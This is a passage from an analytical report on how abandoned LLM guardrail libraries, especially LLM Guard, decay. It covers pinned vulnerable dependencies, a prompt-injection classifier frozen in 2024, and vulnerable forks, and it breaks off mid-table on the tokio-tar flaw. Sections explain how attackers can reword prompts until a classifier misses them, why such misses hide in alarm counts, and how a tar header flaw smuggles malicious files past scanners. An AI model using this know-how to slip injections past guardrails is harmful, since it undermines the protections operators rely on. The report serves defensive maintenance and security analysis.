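Acquisitions look more important for guardrails than they do in Coelho and Valente's survey, partly because there have been so many. Protect AI bought Laiyer in January 2024, and Cisco bought Robust Intelligence that October. Apple bought WhyLabs in January 2025, according to Cankurt's *WhyLabs* entry. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI that July, and the security company Check Point bought Lakera, which sells a hosted guardrail, in September. With five purchases in 20 months among a small group of companies, a project that stops for any reason is likely to stop shortly before or after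 one of them.

Lack of time or interest, common reasons in the general survey, would explain the end of Vigil at least as well as the sale of its author's employer to Cisco. Cisco now lists the author, Swanda, as one of its AI security researchers, but Vigil's last push came more than eight months before the acquisition, and the repository was in his own account. In Help Net Security's *Vigil*, he said the tool was more a demonstration of what was possible than something he expected people to use directly in production.

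On 23 January, WhyLabs (2025) made its whole commercial platform open source, and it kept the hosted service running for existing customers only until 9 March. The company had been paying people to maintain the code, but it was closing its business. Its LangKit project was already open source, and the repository remained online. If work on LangKit has stopped, a likely reason is that it no longer has a business funding it.

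A paid product can draw work away from a free tool even without an acquisition. In Vigil's documentation, *Security scanner for LLM prompts*, Swanda calls the software experimental and refers businesses to the AI firewall his employer sells. On its product page, *LLM Security without compromising cost, speed, and accuracy*, Protect AI promised a commercial LLM Guard "coming soon". The company also sold Layer, which monitors AI applications while they run. According to Cankurt's *Protect AI Guardian* entry, Layer is now part of Prisma AIRS.

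The same entry shows how a paid product can support a free tool instead. Guardian, Protect AI's paid scanner for model files, adds access controls and policy enforcement to the open-source ModelScan, so improvements to ModelScan can also benefit the paid product. NVIDIA may have a similar incentive. The release notes *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.16.0* (2025) explain how to speed up NVIDIA's NemoGuard models when they run inside the free library, so the library gives people a reason to use those models.

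A company seems more likely to maintain a free tool if its paid product uses the tool's code than if the product only does the same job. Palo Alto Networks could sell runtime protection without LLM Guard, but maintaining ModelScan helps it maintain its paid product Guardian. Two tools from one company are weak evidence for a general rule, but this difference explains why ModelScan survived longer than LLM Guard, which the acquisition alone can't explain.

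### Key developers and research papers

LLM Guard depended heavily on one person. Ecosyste.ms calculates a "development distribution score", the share of commits by everyone except the busiest developer. LLM Guard scored 0.198, so one person had made about 80% of its 479 commits and 15 others had made the rest. Rebuff scored 0.475, so its busiest developer had made just over half of its 314 commits.

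A project like this can stop when one employee leaves or changes jobs within the company. Avelino and colleagues found that new core developers can rescue a project. To do so they need permission to change the code, and on a company's repository the company decides who gets that permission. The scores show that LLM Guard was vulnerable to losing a key developer, but not whether it lost one. Commit counts can also exaggerate one person's role, because a developer who saves work in many small steps gets more credit than one who submits a large change at once.

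By comparison, beam counts 79 contributors to Guardrails AI. Someone who leaves is easier to replace in a larger group, although many of the 79 may have made only one small change.

The end of a paper or grant more plausibly explains the abandonment of testing tools than of guardrail libraries. Most of the robustness tools that Owotogbe and colleagues examined accompany a research paper. After publication, researchers move on to new projects, students graduate, and the grant may no longer cover maintenance. The study recorded when tools became inactive but not why, so it can't show how many stopped for these reasons. PromptBench, the only archived tool in the study, also began as research, although Microsoft can afford to maintain it. Research groups at companies, like those at universities, may be unwilling to assign enough staff time to finished work.

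None of the guardrail projects discussed here is known to have stopped because a grant ran out. That may reflect which tools became popular. A company that wants to sell something alongside a guardrail has to keep the guardrail working in live applications, while a testing tool can serve its purpose once its developers have published their results.

### Archiving as a warning and as a dead end

Archiving at least makes a project's status clear, because an archived repository carries a notice at the top. Ben calls it "more honest than letting a repo rot silently". Counterfit is an example of the alternative. Two and a half years after its last recorded push, its page still listed support for Windows and macOS as a work in progress, with a request to "stay tuned for updates". A developer who finds that page has to check the commit history to learn that the project has been inactive.

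Archiving also removes some ways for users to help one another. In early 2026, LLM Guard had 18 open issues and 16 open pull requests. Nobody can now merge any pull requests that were still open in July, even if the fix is correct and a volunteer has tested it. Unless the owner reopens the repository, volunteers have to continue the work elsewhere, as the publisher of the LLM Guard Rails fork has done.

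Some LLM Guard users can't easily switch to another tool. LLM Guard runs on a company's own machines, so a hospital or bank that must keep its prompts in-house can use it. Cankurt points out that a hosted service such as Lakera Guard would receive every prompt. NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI also run in-house, but moving to either means rewriting and retesting the checks. NeMo Guardrails has its own language for describing how a conversation may go.

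Ben, whose company sells AI gateways, recommends switching to one. A gateway is a separate service that checks traffic on its way to the model. He estimates that most teams use only about four of LLM Guard's scanners, which would make the move easier, but acknowledges that gateways usually lack LLM Guard's checks for bias and for the validity of replies. A team that relies on the Vault to restore customers' names would also need a replacement that can do the same.

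Most of these difficulties come from the end of maintenance and would exist even if Protect AI had stopped work without telling anyone. Archiving an abandoned guardrail is better for users than silence because they at least get a warning.

By May 2026, LLM Guard had gone a year without a release, but its PyPI page still had no warning about this for people installing it. WhyLabs, by contrast, gave customers of its hosted service 45 days' notice before closing it, along with the source code they would need to run the platform themselves.

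## What decays in a guardrail that is no longer updated

Protect AI archived LLM Guard in July 2026. This did not change the copies people had already installed, but those copies get worse as developers find flaws in the packages LLM Guard depends on, new versions of Python come out, and attackers write prompts unlike the ones its classifier learned from.

### Flaws in dependencies

LLM Guard pins transformers, the library that loads its classifiers, to one exact version, so users can miss security fixes. Protect AI pinned it to version 4.39.3 in the requirements file from about mid-2024. Python's package manager, pip, then installs that version without warning, even if a later one has fixed a security flaw.

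If the developer hears about the flaw and makes the application require transformers 4.52.1 or later, no version of transformers will meet both that requirement and LLM Guard's. If the application accepts any release of LLM Guard, pip searches older releases for one with looser limits and may install one that lacks later fixes. Otherwise, pip stops with an error.

Transformers 4.52.1 fixed a flaw described in OSV's *GHSA-phhr-52qp-3mj4* (2025), which dates from 7 July 2025, seven weeks after LLM Guard's last release. Transformers tested whether a web address belonged to YouTube by looking only at how the address began. Because an address can include a username before the site's name, an attacker could put YouTube's address there and send the program to a different site. OSV's description gives 4.49.0 as the last affected version, but its detailed list runs up to 4.52.0. Version 4.39.3 is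 affected either way.

The successor fork, LLM Guard Rails, lists this flaw among its fixes, which suggests that the code it copied still required an affected version, though Protect AI may have raised the pin before its last release. The fork's publisher calls the flaw critical, while OSV rates it Low, at 3.5 out of 10. The lower rating seems more accurate for LLM Guard's users, because the faulty code handles images and LLM Guard's scanners check text.

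The fork's list also includes CVE-2026-26007, a flaw in cryptography, a Python package for encryption and digital signatures. OSV's *CVE-2026-26007* (2026) rates it High, at 8.2, and gives 46.0.5 as the fixed version. It lets an attacker learn part of a private key. Two computers can agree on a shared secret by exchanging public keys, which are points on an elliptic curve. Each computer multiplies the point it receives, P, by its own private number, d. The package didn't check that P came from the large group of points that makes this safe. An attacker could send a point for which adding r copies together gives zero, where r is small. Writing d as qr + s, with s the remainder after dividing by r, gives:

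$$dP = q(rP) + sP = sP$$

The result depends only on s. If r is 4, there are four possible results, and an attacker who works out which one occurred learns the last two binary digits of d.

The flaw is less alarming than its rating suggests. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-26007* describes it as difficult to exploit. Kehrer (2026), announcing the fix on behalf of the package's maintainers, wrote that the flaw affects only binary curves, which real applications rarely use. The refund example doesn't require LLM Guard to accept a stranger's public key.

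The case shows how a fix can reach a guardrail through another package. LLM Guard's mid-2024 file doesn't mention the cryptography package. The fork's remedy was to require version 2.2.362 or later of presidio-anonymizer, the part of Presidio that replaces personal data, so LLM Guard apparently gets cryptography through Presidio. The cryptography fix came out on 10 February 2026. CERN's *presidio-analyzer 2.2.362* (2026), a copy of the page for Presidio's companion package, dates that version to 15 March, 33 days later.

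Whether a Presidio fix then reaches LLM Guard users depends on how LLM Guard words its version requirement. The mid-2024 file allowed any presidio-anonymizer version from 2.2 up to, but not including, 3, so a new installation would normally get the fix without any work from Protect AI. An existing installation would keep its old version, because pip by default doesn't upgrade a dependency that still meets the requirements. An exact pin, like the one on transformers, would keep the fix out of both new and existing installations.

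The same file also capped PyTorch, the framework that runs the classifiers, at version 2.3.0, which matters more than either of these. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a critical flaw in PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 that lets a malicious file of model weights run code on the machine that loads it. LLM Guard loads model weights but specifies the exact revision, so an attacker would probably have to persuade a developer to load some other model. Anyone who still runs that version of LLM Guard can't move to a PyTorch version without this flaw unless they exceed the cap.

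Ben argues that users of an archived library must patch such flaws in a fork or leave them unpatched. They can also override the library's limits on dependency versions. If a developer installs LLM Guard and then a newer version of transformers than it allows, pip reports the conflict but completes the installation. The developer then has to check whether the scanners still work.

Upgrading a library to fix a security flaw sometimes conflicts with the versions other libraries require. Chainguard, a company that supplies security-patched software, ran into this when it tried to fix a transformers flaw in a package for running language models on NVIDIA chips. According to Chainguard's *CGA-3rqg-454m-3xjf*, moving from transformers 4.50.0 to the fixed version, 4.53.0, broke the build because other machine-learning libraries were tied to particular versions. The company marked the flaw as waiting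 for a fix from the original developers. Waiting is reasonable when a project is maintained, but nobody is working on a fix for LLM Guard.

Maintained guardrails can also hold users to vulnerable versions of a dependency. elfrost's *guardrails-ai/guardrails* (2026), a May security scan of Guardrails AI, found seven known vulnerability entries that applied because the project set an upper limit on the version of litellm, a library for calling models from different companies. elfrost reported this in a public issue, and the project's maintainers can raise the limit and publish a release.

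### How common vulnerable dependencies are

Liu and colleagues compared the dependencies of 52 repositories that contain the code of language models, such as StarCoder, with 890 known flaws. None of the repositories is a guardrail library, but they use many of the same packages. Of the 33 that declared their dependencies in a file, 25 (76%) allowed at least one version with a known flaw. The Transformers package was affected most often, in 18 of its 22 version entries.

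Known flaws affected 19.8% of exact pins and 28.5% of version ranges, but this doesn't show that pinning is safer. The researchers counted a range as vulnerable if it included any flawed version, yet a new installation usually gets the newest version the range allows, where the flaw may be fixed. A flawed exact pin installs the flaw every time, so pinning is probably worse for a package nobody updates. The researchers also didn't test whether the repositories ever ran the faulty code, so the 76% figure measures exposure and overstates how many repositories an attacker could exploit.

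The makers of the dependencies had fixed 68.9% of the flaws before anyone published them. They fixed another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days, and only 3.1% had no fix. There was often no sign that the downstream projects had responded, and only nine of the 52 had merged a change related to a vulnerability. Half of the updates came within 11 days of the fixed version, and the slowest took 502 days. These times exclude updates that nobody made, so they describe only projects that someone was maintaining.

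The flaws had been in the packages for a median of 56.2 months before publication, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Developers will therefore probably keep finding flaws for years in the package versions that were current at LLM Guard's last release.

The total of 890 is a poor guide to how many will affect LLM Guard. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible accounted for 71% of it, and none of them is among the twelve requirements in LLM Guard's mid-2024 file.

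### Compatibility

LLM Guard also limits which Python versions it runs on. The mid-2024 file accepted 3.9 to 3.11 but not 3.12, which had been out for more than seven months. The developers later raised the limit, and Snyk's *llm-guard* page shows that LLM Guard 0.3.15 also accepted 3.12.

LMartinezEXEX reported in an issue on LLM Guard's repository, *Support Python 3.13 (relax python_requires upper bound)*, that pip refused to install the package on Python 3.13.2, and asked the developers to raise or drop the limit on Python versions. Python 3.13 had been stable since October 2024. The successor fork advertises support for 3.13 and 3.14 as an addition, so the original probably never got it. Cautious users might not expect the problem, because LLM Guard's PyPI page lists only a minimum version, Python 3.9.

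This kind of decay is predictable because a new version of Python comes out every October and gets security fixes for five years. Teams can stay on Python 3.12 with security fixes until about October 2028. The limit will become a problem sooner if another package in the same application needs a newer Python.

Lost compatibility is also the easiest decay to notice, because installation fails and the error message shows why. Users can edit the Python version limit in their own copy or tell pip to ignore it, but LLM Guard will then run only if its dependencies work on that version too. The mid-2024 file's cap on PyTorch would have caused a second failure, because PyTorch 2.3.0 has no prebuilt package for Python 3.13. LMartinezEXEX suggested running the project's automated tests on the new version and listing whatever broke, which is most of the work of supporting it.

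A team can avoid incompatibility by saving LLM Guard in a container, which bundles it with Python and every dependency at a fixed version. The container will run the same way for a very long time. This is the most reliable protection against incompatibility, but it makes the dependency problem worse because the container keeps every flaw those versions had on the day the team built it.

### The classifier from May 2024

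Protect AI last updated its prompt-injection classifier on Hugging Face on 28 May 2024, but people and automated systems kept downloading it. A copy of the company's *LLM Security* model collection, made at least a year later, shows about 293,000 downloads for the classifier, a count that normally covers the previous 30 days. The classifier's predecessor, which LLM Guard stopped using in 2024, still had 21,900.

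Protect AI did not expect the classifier to last this long. Its launch post, *NEW to LLM Guard*, called the security of language models "a moving target" and pointed out that models of this size are cheap enough to retrain "potentially weekly". The company planned to train more accurate versions over the following quarter, but only for customers of Layer, its paid product.

Protect AI published two sets of scores for the classifier. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are injections, and recall is the share of injections that the classifier flags.

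| Test data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's evaluation set | 99.93% | 99.92% | 99.94% |
| 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training | 95.25% | 91.59% | 99.74% |

The error rate rose from 0.07% to 4.75% when the prompts came from a different source, even though no time had passed. Judging by the second row, about half of the 20,000 prompts were injections. The classifier missed about 26 of those and wrongly flagged about 920 of the roughly 9,900 harmless prompts, or 9%. Unfamiliar data mostly caused false alarms in this test. New attacks could instead mostly cause missed injections, because attackers can keep rewording a prompt until the classifier lets it through. The people who wrote the prompts in Protect AI's datasets had no chance to do that against this model.

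A more recent assessment comes from PIsberg's *llm-fw*, a firewall for language-model traffic whose mid-2026 version offers Protect AI's classifier as an optional stage. On prompts that hadn't been used to tune the firewall, adding the classifier roughly doubled the share of attacks caught by the fast early checks, with almost no extra false alarms. PIsberg recommends it for catching attacks with new wording. The classifier was therefore still useful two years after its last update. However, the description gives no recall figure for the classifier itself, and doubling a low share can still leave many attacks undetected.

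Neither Protect AI's scores nor PIsberg's comparison isolates the effect of age. Measuring it would require running the same weights on attacks collected in the same way in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and comparing the share missed in each year. It is reasonable to expect the classifier to miss more than it used to, but we can't say how much more without such a test. A low score on a newer dataset wouldn't isolate the effect of age either, because the dataset might be harder, or include jailbreaks and languages other than English, which the classifier never covered. Protect AI removed most jailbreaks from the training data because it thought a separate model should detect them.

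In principle, outsiders can repair the classifier. Its licence allows anyone to retrain it and publish the result, and developers can specify a different model for LLM Guard's injection scanner. The data is harder to reproduce, because Protect AI names only seven of the 22 public datasets it used and added its own examples, based partly on reports from LLM Guard's users. Anyone who retrains the model has to collect recent attacks, label them and check that the new version doesn't flag more harmless text than the old one.

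Other developers can work around the classifier's weaknesses without retraining it. In PIsberg's firewall, a second language model can review uncertain scores, between 0.5 and 0.9. The firewall also reduces a block to a warning when a prompt only quotes or translates an attack, the classifier's main source of false alarms according to PIsberg. A separate multilingual model covers other languages. These additions are more software to maintain, and they do little against attacks that the classifier confidently scores as harmless.

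### Why missed attacks are hard to notice

A missed injection is harder to notice than a crash, which makes requests fail and leaves an error in the log that someone has to deal with. The classifier gives the injection the same label and the same kind of low score that it gives a customer's question about a refund, and the application carries on. Nobody can tell the two apart from the scanner's output, because the only record of whether the text was an attack is the classifier's mistaken answer.

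Counting alarms is a poor way to notice that a classifier is missing more attacks. Suppose an application handles 10,000 requests a day, 100 of them attacks, and the classifier wrongly flags 9% of the harmless ones, as it did in Protect AI's test. That produces 891 false alarms a day. If the classifier also catches 99 of the attacks, the team sees 990 alarms. If new attack techniques reduce the number caught to 60, the team sees 951. Missed attacks have risen from one a day to 40, but total alarms have fallen by only 4%, which ordinary daily variation could easily hide. A team that did notice the drop might conclude that fewer people were attacking the application.

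False alarms, by contrast, make customers complain. A team that responds by raising the threshold for flagging text will get fewer complaints and miss more attacks. To measure the misses, the team has to label recent attacks and run them through the guardrail regularly.

The usual security advisories for software don't cover this problem. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories that mention language models or related components. The advisories record the affected package, version range, severity and type of coding mistake, but have no field for whether a model played a part, so the researchers had to classify 133 packages by hand. Most of the flaws were familiar, such as code injection.

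Security advisories are poorly suited to a classifier that has fallen behind new attacks. The same version was adequate when it was released, so there is no faulty range of versions to list and often no fixed version to recommend. pypistats.com's *llm-guard* page reports no known vulnerabilities in LLM Guard's last release, and so does depscope.dev. Both reports can be accurate about published advisories while the classifier misses more attacks every month.

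### Checks that keep working

Some of LLM Guard's scanners should not get worse without updates. The check for card numbers uses length, digit pattern and a checksum, so it will work as long as card issuers keep the same format. BanSubstrings and Regex search for words and patterns supplied by the developer, and JSON tests whether a reply is valid JSON, a format that hardly changes. A company that wants to block a new word can edit its own settings without any help from Protect AI.

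TokenLimit, which rejects texts that are too long for the model, is a little less durable. It counts tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text, and its count becomes less exact because newer models divide text differently. A developer can allow for that by setting a lower limit. The model that finds people's names probably also loses accuracy slowly, since most names in use today were in use in 2024.

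The Secrets scanner, which looks for passwords and access keys, still recognises the formats it already covers. Ben points out that companies keep introducing new key formats, which an outdated scanner can't recognise. A developer who knows a new key's format can add a pattern for it through the Regex scanner in a few minutes, but first has to realise that the Secrets scanner doesn't cover it.

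## Forks and whether security fixes reach them

LLM Guard's licence lets anyone fork it and repair its outdated parts, and at least one developer offers to do so in a fork called LLM Guard Rails. The fork appeared while Protect AI's repository was still open. Its first two releases were on PyPI by 23 June 2026, sixteen days before the date Ben gives for the archiving. The notes for both mention a version of Presidio's anonymizer from around 15 March, so the publisher probably released them between then and late June. By then, LLM Guard had gone at least ten months without a release.

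### What the LLM Guard fork offers

The fork's code is in a personal GitHub account, Nikhilsinghbora, and PyPI's *llm-guardrails-maintained* listing shows no other project from the same publisher. The publisher writes as "we", but PyPI doesn't show whether more than one person does the work. LLM Guard relied heavily on one developer, but a company owned it and could have assigned someone else to it.

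Besides the two dependency flaws, LLM Guard Rails lists three repaired bugs. Anonymize ignored the language a developer had chosen, the injection scanner set up its tokenizer incorrectly, and the scanner for malicious web addresses crashed because a setting was missing. New features include ATRScanner, a way to change a scanner's threshold without reloading its model, and a way to load models already stored on the user's machine.

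These are the publisher's own descriptions, and a user can test most of them.

| Listed by the fork's publisher | How a user could check it |
|---|---|
| Dependency limits that exclude the flawed versions of transformers and cryptography | Read the package's dependency list, then run the scanners with the versions it installs |
| Support for Python 3.13 and 3.14 | Install the fork on each version and run its tests |
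| Three repaired bugs | Reproduce each bug in LLM Guard 0.3.16, then try the same thing in the fork |
| ATRScanner, with more than ten built-in patterns for threats to AI agents | Run the patterns on recent attacks, since the publisher gives no detection rate |
| More frequent releases than the original | Compare the release dates on PyPI |
| Timely answers to bug reports | Compare the dates of reports and replies on GitHub |

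The publisher's two releases support its claim, but the comparison is with a project that had published none since May 2025. The second release lists the same fixes as the first, LLM Guard Rails 0.3.17, and its source file is less than a kilobyte larger.

Neither release's notes mention a retrained injection classifier. If the fork still loads Protect AI's model from May 2024, its injection scanner will miss the same attacks as the original's. ATRScanner may catch some of them, but it relies on a short list of fixed patterns, which attackers can evade more easily than a classifier by rewording their prompts. The fork therefore looks more useful for keeping LLM Guard installable and its dependencies safe than for detecting new attacks.

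The publisher uploaded both releases with a command-line program and without Trusted Publishing, as Protect AI did with its last release. PyPI shows a hash for each file, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. A matching hash proves that a user received the file the publisher uploaded, but not that the publisher built it from the code on GitHub. Checking that requires comparing the file with the code.

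### Why people fork, and how few forks stay active

LLM Guard had 211 forks in May 2025, the month of its last release, according to Ecosyste.ms. Ecosyste.ms counted 292 by October 2025, and a year later Cankurt reported 468. More than half of the forks date from after Protect AI stopped publishing releases. GitHub's fork count rises when someone copies the repository, even if they never change the code.

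People also fork software for reasons other than proposing a change. Some adapt it to a purpose its developers don't serve, as Sony did with a version of the Linux kernel for its Xperia phones. Others fork after a dispute, or because the maintainers reject their changes or don't reply. A company may also fork a package its own product needs. Guardrails AI, for example, maintains a fork of the package jsonformer, which is listed on PyPI.

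Ben thinks a private fork of LLM Guard makes sense only for an organisation that must run security tools from source code it controls and has staff to maintain that code indefinitely. Without the staff, he writes, the fork is "the archived repo with extra steps". He sells an alternative, but his point about staffing doesn't depend on that. A team that copies LLM Guard and changes nothing still has the same outdated dependencies and is now responsible for fixing them.

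The best estimate of how many forks are actively developed comes from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*. They collected the forks of 2,000 of the most-starred software projects on GitHub and counted a fork as active if it had a commit in the past 12 months, at least ten stars and at least 100 commits that didn't come from the original project.

Only 3,820 forks qualified as active, which is 0.066% of the 5,801,648 the researchers collected, or 0.13% of the 2,900,824 left after they removed projects that weren't really software. The paper's figure of 0.08% matches neither percentage. At a rate of 0.13%, 468 forks would be expected to include 0.6 active forks.

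That calculation is rough, because forks of very popular projects may be more likely to be throwaway copies. The criteria are also strict. If a bank kept a private fork of LLM Guard and edited three lines a year to keep it safe, the fork would not qualify, even though it met the bank's needs. LLM Guard Rails may not have 100 commits of its own either.

### How a flaw spreads through a fork family

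A fork family is an original repository and all its forks. Git, which records their history, gives each commit an identifier calculated from its contents and the commits before it. A fork therefore has the same commit identifiers as the original up to the point where someone copied it. Every commit the fork's developers add afterwards has an identifier that doesn't exist in the original.

OSV finds vulnerable commits by examining the repository named in an advisory. It therefore identifies commits that a fork shares with that repository but misses the fork's own commits, even if they contain the same faulty code.

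In the example below, commit B introduces a flaw and commit E fixes it. Someone forks the project at C and adds commits P and Q. The fork's developer later merges the original's work up to E, which produces commit M.

```
original   A --- B --- C --- D --- E --- F
                        \           \
fork                     P --- Q --- M
```

Lefeuvre and colleagues start at the introducing commit and work forward through every later commit in the whole family. A commit counts as patched if it is a fix itself or if any of its parents (the commits it directly builds on) is patched:

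$$\text{patched}(c) = (c \in \text{Fixes}) \;\lor \bigvee_{p \,\in\, \text{parents}(c)} \text{patched}(p)$$

| Commit | Parents | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | Not affected | Comes before the flaw |
| B | A | Unpatched | Introduces the flaw |
| C, D | B, C | Unpatched | Neither is a fix, and neither has a patched parent |
| E | D | Patched | Is the fix |
| F | E | Patched | Its parent E is patched |
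| P, Q | C, P | Unpatched | Neither is a fix, and neither has a patched parent |
| M | Q, E | Patched | One parent, E, is patched |

A scan of the original alone would find B, C and D but miss P and Q, the commits the fork's users run. If the developer never makes the merge, the fork has a one-day vulnerability for as long as Q remains its latest commit.

The researchers' example is PANDA, a tool for analysing how programs behave, which began as a fork of the computer emulator QEMU. A severe QEMU flaw, CVE-2019-13164, was present in the first commit of QEMU's Git history, so PANDA inherited it. QEMU's developers fixed it, but PANDA had been developed separately for more than a decade and rarely took commits from QEMU. Its latest version still lacked the fix.

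The rule can mislabel both patched and unpatched commits. A fork's developer can cherry-pick E, which means copying only its change instead of merging. The copy gets a new identifier and has Q as its only parent, so the rule labels it unpatched although the flaw is gone. If the developer merges but resolves a conflict by keeping the fork's faulty lines, the rule still labels M patched.

Until version 0.3.16, LLM Guard had a redaction flaw that let a repeated word through. Any fork made before the fix and never updated still has the flaw. Nobody assigned it a vulnerability number, and Lefeuvre and colleagues' method can't find these forks because it needs an advisory that names the faulty and fixed commits.

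Archiving a project also means that the next fix has to start in a fork, when fixes would usually start in the original. If the publisher of LLM Guard Rails fixes a new flaw, the owners of the other forks will have to find that fix in a project they may never have heard of.

### Forks that lack a known fix

Lefeuvre and colleagues applied their rule to a May 2024 copy of Software Heritage, an archive of public source code with more than 5 billion commits. They started from 7,162 repositories with vulnerable commits in the OSV database. They found 2.2 million forks with at least one presumably vulnerable commit that the original didn't contain. In 1.7 million of these forks, the latest commit on at least one branch still lacked the fix.

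Such forks are spread very unevenly. Affected originals had an average of 432 each, but the median was five, and at least a quarter had none. The forks were on 312 hosting sites, with 97% on GitHub.

Most of the 1.7 million are probably copies that nobody uses. The researchers therefore narrowed the list to severe flaws in forks that have users, then checked the remaining cases by hand, counting each flaw in each fork as one case.

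| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Latest commit lacks a known fix | 1.7 million forks |
| More than 100 stars and more than 10 forks of its own | 1,364 forks, in 30,665 pairs |
| Severe flaw in the main branch, and fork neither archived nor silent since the start of 2023 | 1,040 pairs |
| Fork still contains every file that the fix changed | 586 pairs |
| OSV identifies the fix precisely, and the fork has no copy of it | 195 pairs |
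| A researcher read the code and found no equivalent fix | 135 pairs |

The manual check confirmed 135 of the 195 audited pairs (69%). Two forks accounted for more than half of the 195 pairs, and one of them had 100 flaws. Without those two forks, the confirmed share falls to 60%.

The other 60 pairs were false positives, where the fork's developers had fixed the flaw in a way the software didn't recognise. A developer may write a different fix, or remove the flaw while rewriting that part of the program. The researchers had already removed the easier cases by comparing patch IDs, which are computed from the change alone, so two commits that make the same change share a patch ID even if their commit identifiers differ.

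The prototype that produced the 1.7 million figure didn't make that comparison. It detected a cherry-pick only if the commit message contained Git's standard note about where the change came from, which Git adds only on request. Its precision on the same sample was 0.41, which implies that it flagged about 330 pairs and that the fork's developers had already copied the fix in roughly 135 of them.

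The 41% figure comes only from popular forks that still contained the relevant files, so it can't be used to estimate how many of all 1.7 million forks are vulnerable. Divergence alone would change the result. In 43% of the pairs, the fork no longer had one of the files that the fix changed, so the pair was excluded. Some of those forks may still be vulnerable, for instance if their developers had moved the faulty code to another file.

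The researchers then wrote to the forks' maintainers, leaving out eight pairs in forks marked as deprecated or not meant for use. Of the 13 replies, nine confirmed the flaw and four rejected it. All 13 cases had already passed the manual check, which suggests that reading the code isn't enough to confirm a flaw. If 69% of the 135 are real, the share of the original 195 is closer to 48%. That estimate is very uncertain because, with only 13 replies, the confirmation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 87%.

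A maintainer of Sony's Xperia kernel explained that some warnings are false alarms because they concern code for processors the fork doesn't use. Sony's fork runs on ARM chips, so a flaw in the kernel's code for Intel-style chips doesn't affect it. Lefeuvre and colleagues call a fork "vulnerable" if it lacks a known fix, but they didn't test whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

The replies also help explain why fixes don't reach some forks. Sony's maintainers repaired two flaws within days of hearing about them. Most of the maintainers who replied ran less active forks, and they acknowledged the problem but lacked the resources to deal with it. A better warning system would help maintainers like Sony's much more than those who lack resources.

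Lefeuvre and colleagues cite an earlier study of two blockchain projects that also found unpatched flaws, in 13 of 16 forks. That rate is higher than their own audit would suggest for forks in general, but blockchain forks are commercial targets whose code stays close to the original, so a flaw is more likely to carry over.

### Fixes that never leave a fork

Lefeuvre and colleagues could find only flaws that had an advisory. Zhu and colleagues studied what happens to the work done in forks, whether or not anyone has reported a flaw. The 3,820 active forks they studied belonged to 977 fork families and had 2.9 million commits of their own.

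In the median fork, 6.92% of commits ever appeared in a pull request to the original, counting only exact identifier matches. Including commits that developers had rewritten before submitting them raised the median to 7.19%. Across all forks combined, about a third of commits appeared in a pull request, presumably because some large forks contribute much more than the rest.

Maintainers merged about 90% of the pull requests from these forks, so they aren't the main obstacle once a change reaches them. The researchers used a language model to sort 5,000 rejected pull requests by the reasons given in the discussion. Of these, 24.6% involved duplicated or superseded work, 24.1% involved a breach of the project's rules for contributors, and only 17.3% involved a technical objection.

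A low share of commits proposed to the original project isn't necessarily bad. Many changes make sense only in the fork, such as a new name or a feature the original's maintainers don't want. It becomes a problem when nobody proposes a useful fix.

Zhu and colleagues also timed the changes that did spread. They followed 33,767 commits from writing, through merging into the original project, to adoption by the last fork that took them. The median commit took 3.17 days, but one in ten took more than 50. Waiting for forks to pull in the merged change made up 72.9% of the total time. The rest was the time developers took to propose a change and maintainers took to review it.

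The wait is measured until the last adopting fork takes the change, so one slow fork can lengthen the figure for a whole family. Forks that never adopt the change aren't counted, which makes the three-day median far too optimistic as a forecast of when a given fork will receive a security fix. Even forks that update often can be slow. The researchers found 414 forks that had pulled from the original more than 1,000 times and still took over ten days on average.

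To look for missed fixes, they took half a million fork commits that included tests and searched for other repositories in the same family that could use them. A language model judged whether each change was useful beyond its own fork. The software then checked that the target repository had the same files and the same surrounding code. This produced 12,284 pairs of a commit and a repository that lacked it. Two researchers reviewed 300 of the pairs and judged 86% worth sharing, and a third researcher settled disagreements.

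The researchers examined 153 security-related pairs from the results by hand, confirmed 83 (54%) as potential one-day vulnerabilities, and wrote demonstrations of 35. Some of these cases involve missing fixes for published flaws in components such as the Dropbear remote-login software. Others involve weak build settings or insecure configurations, which make an attack easier but are not specific flaws themselves. The researchers confirmed the cases themselves, whereas Lefeuvre and colleagues also asked maintainers.

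The 54% shows that the search finds real gaps often enough to be worth running. It does not measure the share of forks with a security problem, because the search had already selected all 153 pairs as likely to be missing a fix that would apply to their code. Many of the repositories that lacked a fix could also be originals rather than forks.

Getting the fixes adopted was harder. The researchers submitted 73 pull requests, and three had been merged when they wrote the paper. GitHub's anti-abuse systems then restricted their accounts for sending automated requests to many repositories. This defence is reasonable, because an attacker could send malicious "fixes" the same way, but it leaves maintainers to find other people's fixes themselves, and many don't have time.

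Neither study sampled guardrail libraries specifically, and neither was designed to trace the kind of fix that would most help LLM Guard's users, so their findings should be applied to it with caution. LLM Guard's known security problems come mostly from limits on dependency versions. Lefeuvre and colleagues follow flaws in a repository's own code, so they wouldn't count a fork of LLM Guard that still requires a flawed version of transformers. Zhu and colleagues discarded commits that only change dependencies, because forks often need different versions.

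### tokio-tar, a popular fork that was abandoned

A successor fork can also lose its maintainers, as tokio-tar did. This package for the Rust programming language reads tar archives, a common format for bundling files. It began as a fork of async-tar and became the most popular version in its family, with more than 5 million downloads. *TARmageddon (CVE-2025-62518)*, by Edera, the security company that found a serious flaw in tokio-tar, describes what happened.

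A tar archive stores files one after another, each with a header that gives its size. Some files have two headers, an older type called ustar and a newer one called PAX. The flaw in tokio-tar appeared when the PAX header gave the true size and the ustar header gave zero. tokio-tar moved forward by zero bytes instead of skipping the file's contents, then read those contents as the next header. If the file was itself a tar archive, tokio-tar unpacked the files inside it as though they belonged to the outer archive.

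An attacker could publish a Python package with harmless settings in its outer files and a malicious version hidden inside. A security scanner that reads the archive correctly would check only the outer files and approve them. A vulnerable installer would replace the harmless settings with the malicious ones and run the attacker's code.

Edera's developers found the flaw on 21 August 2025 and had patches the next day. Normally they would have sent one patch to the original project. Here they had to deal with four versions:

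| Version | Origin | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| async-tar | The original | Its maintainer wrote a separate patch |
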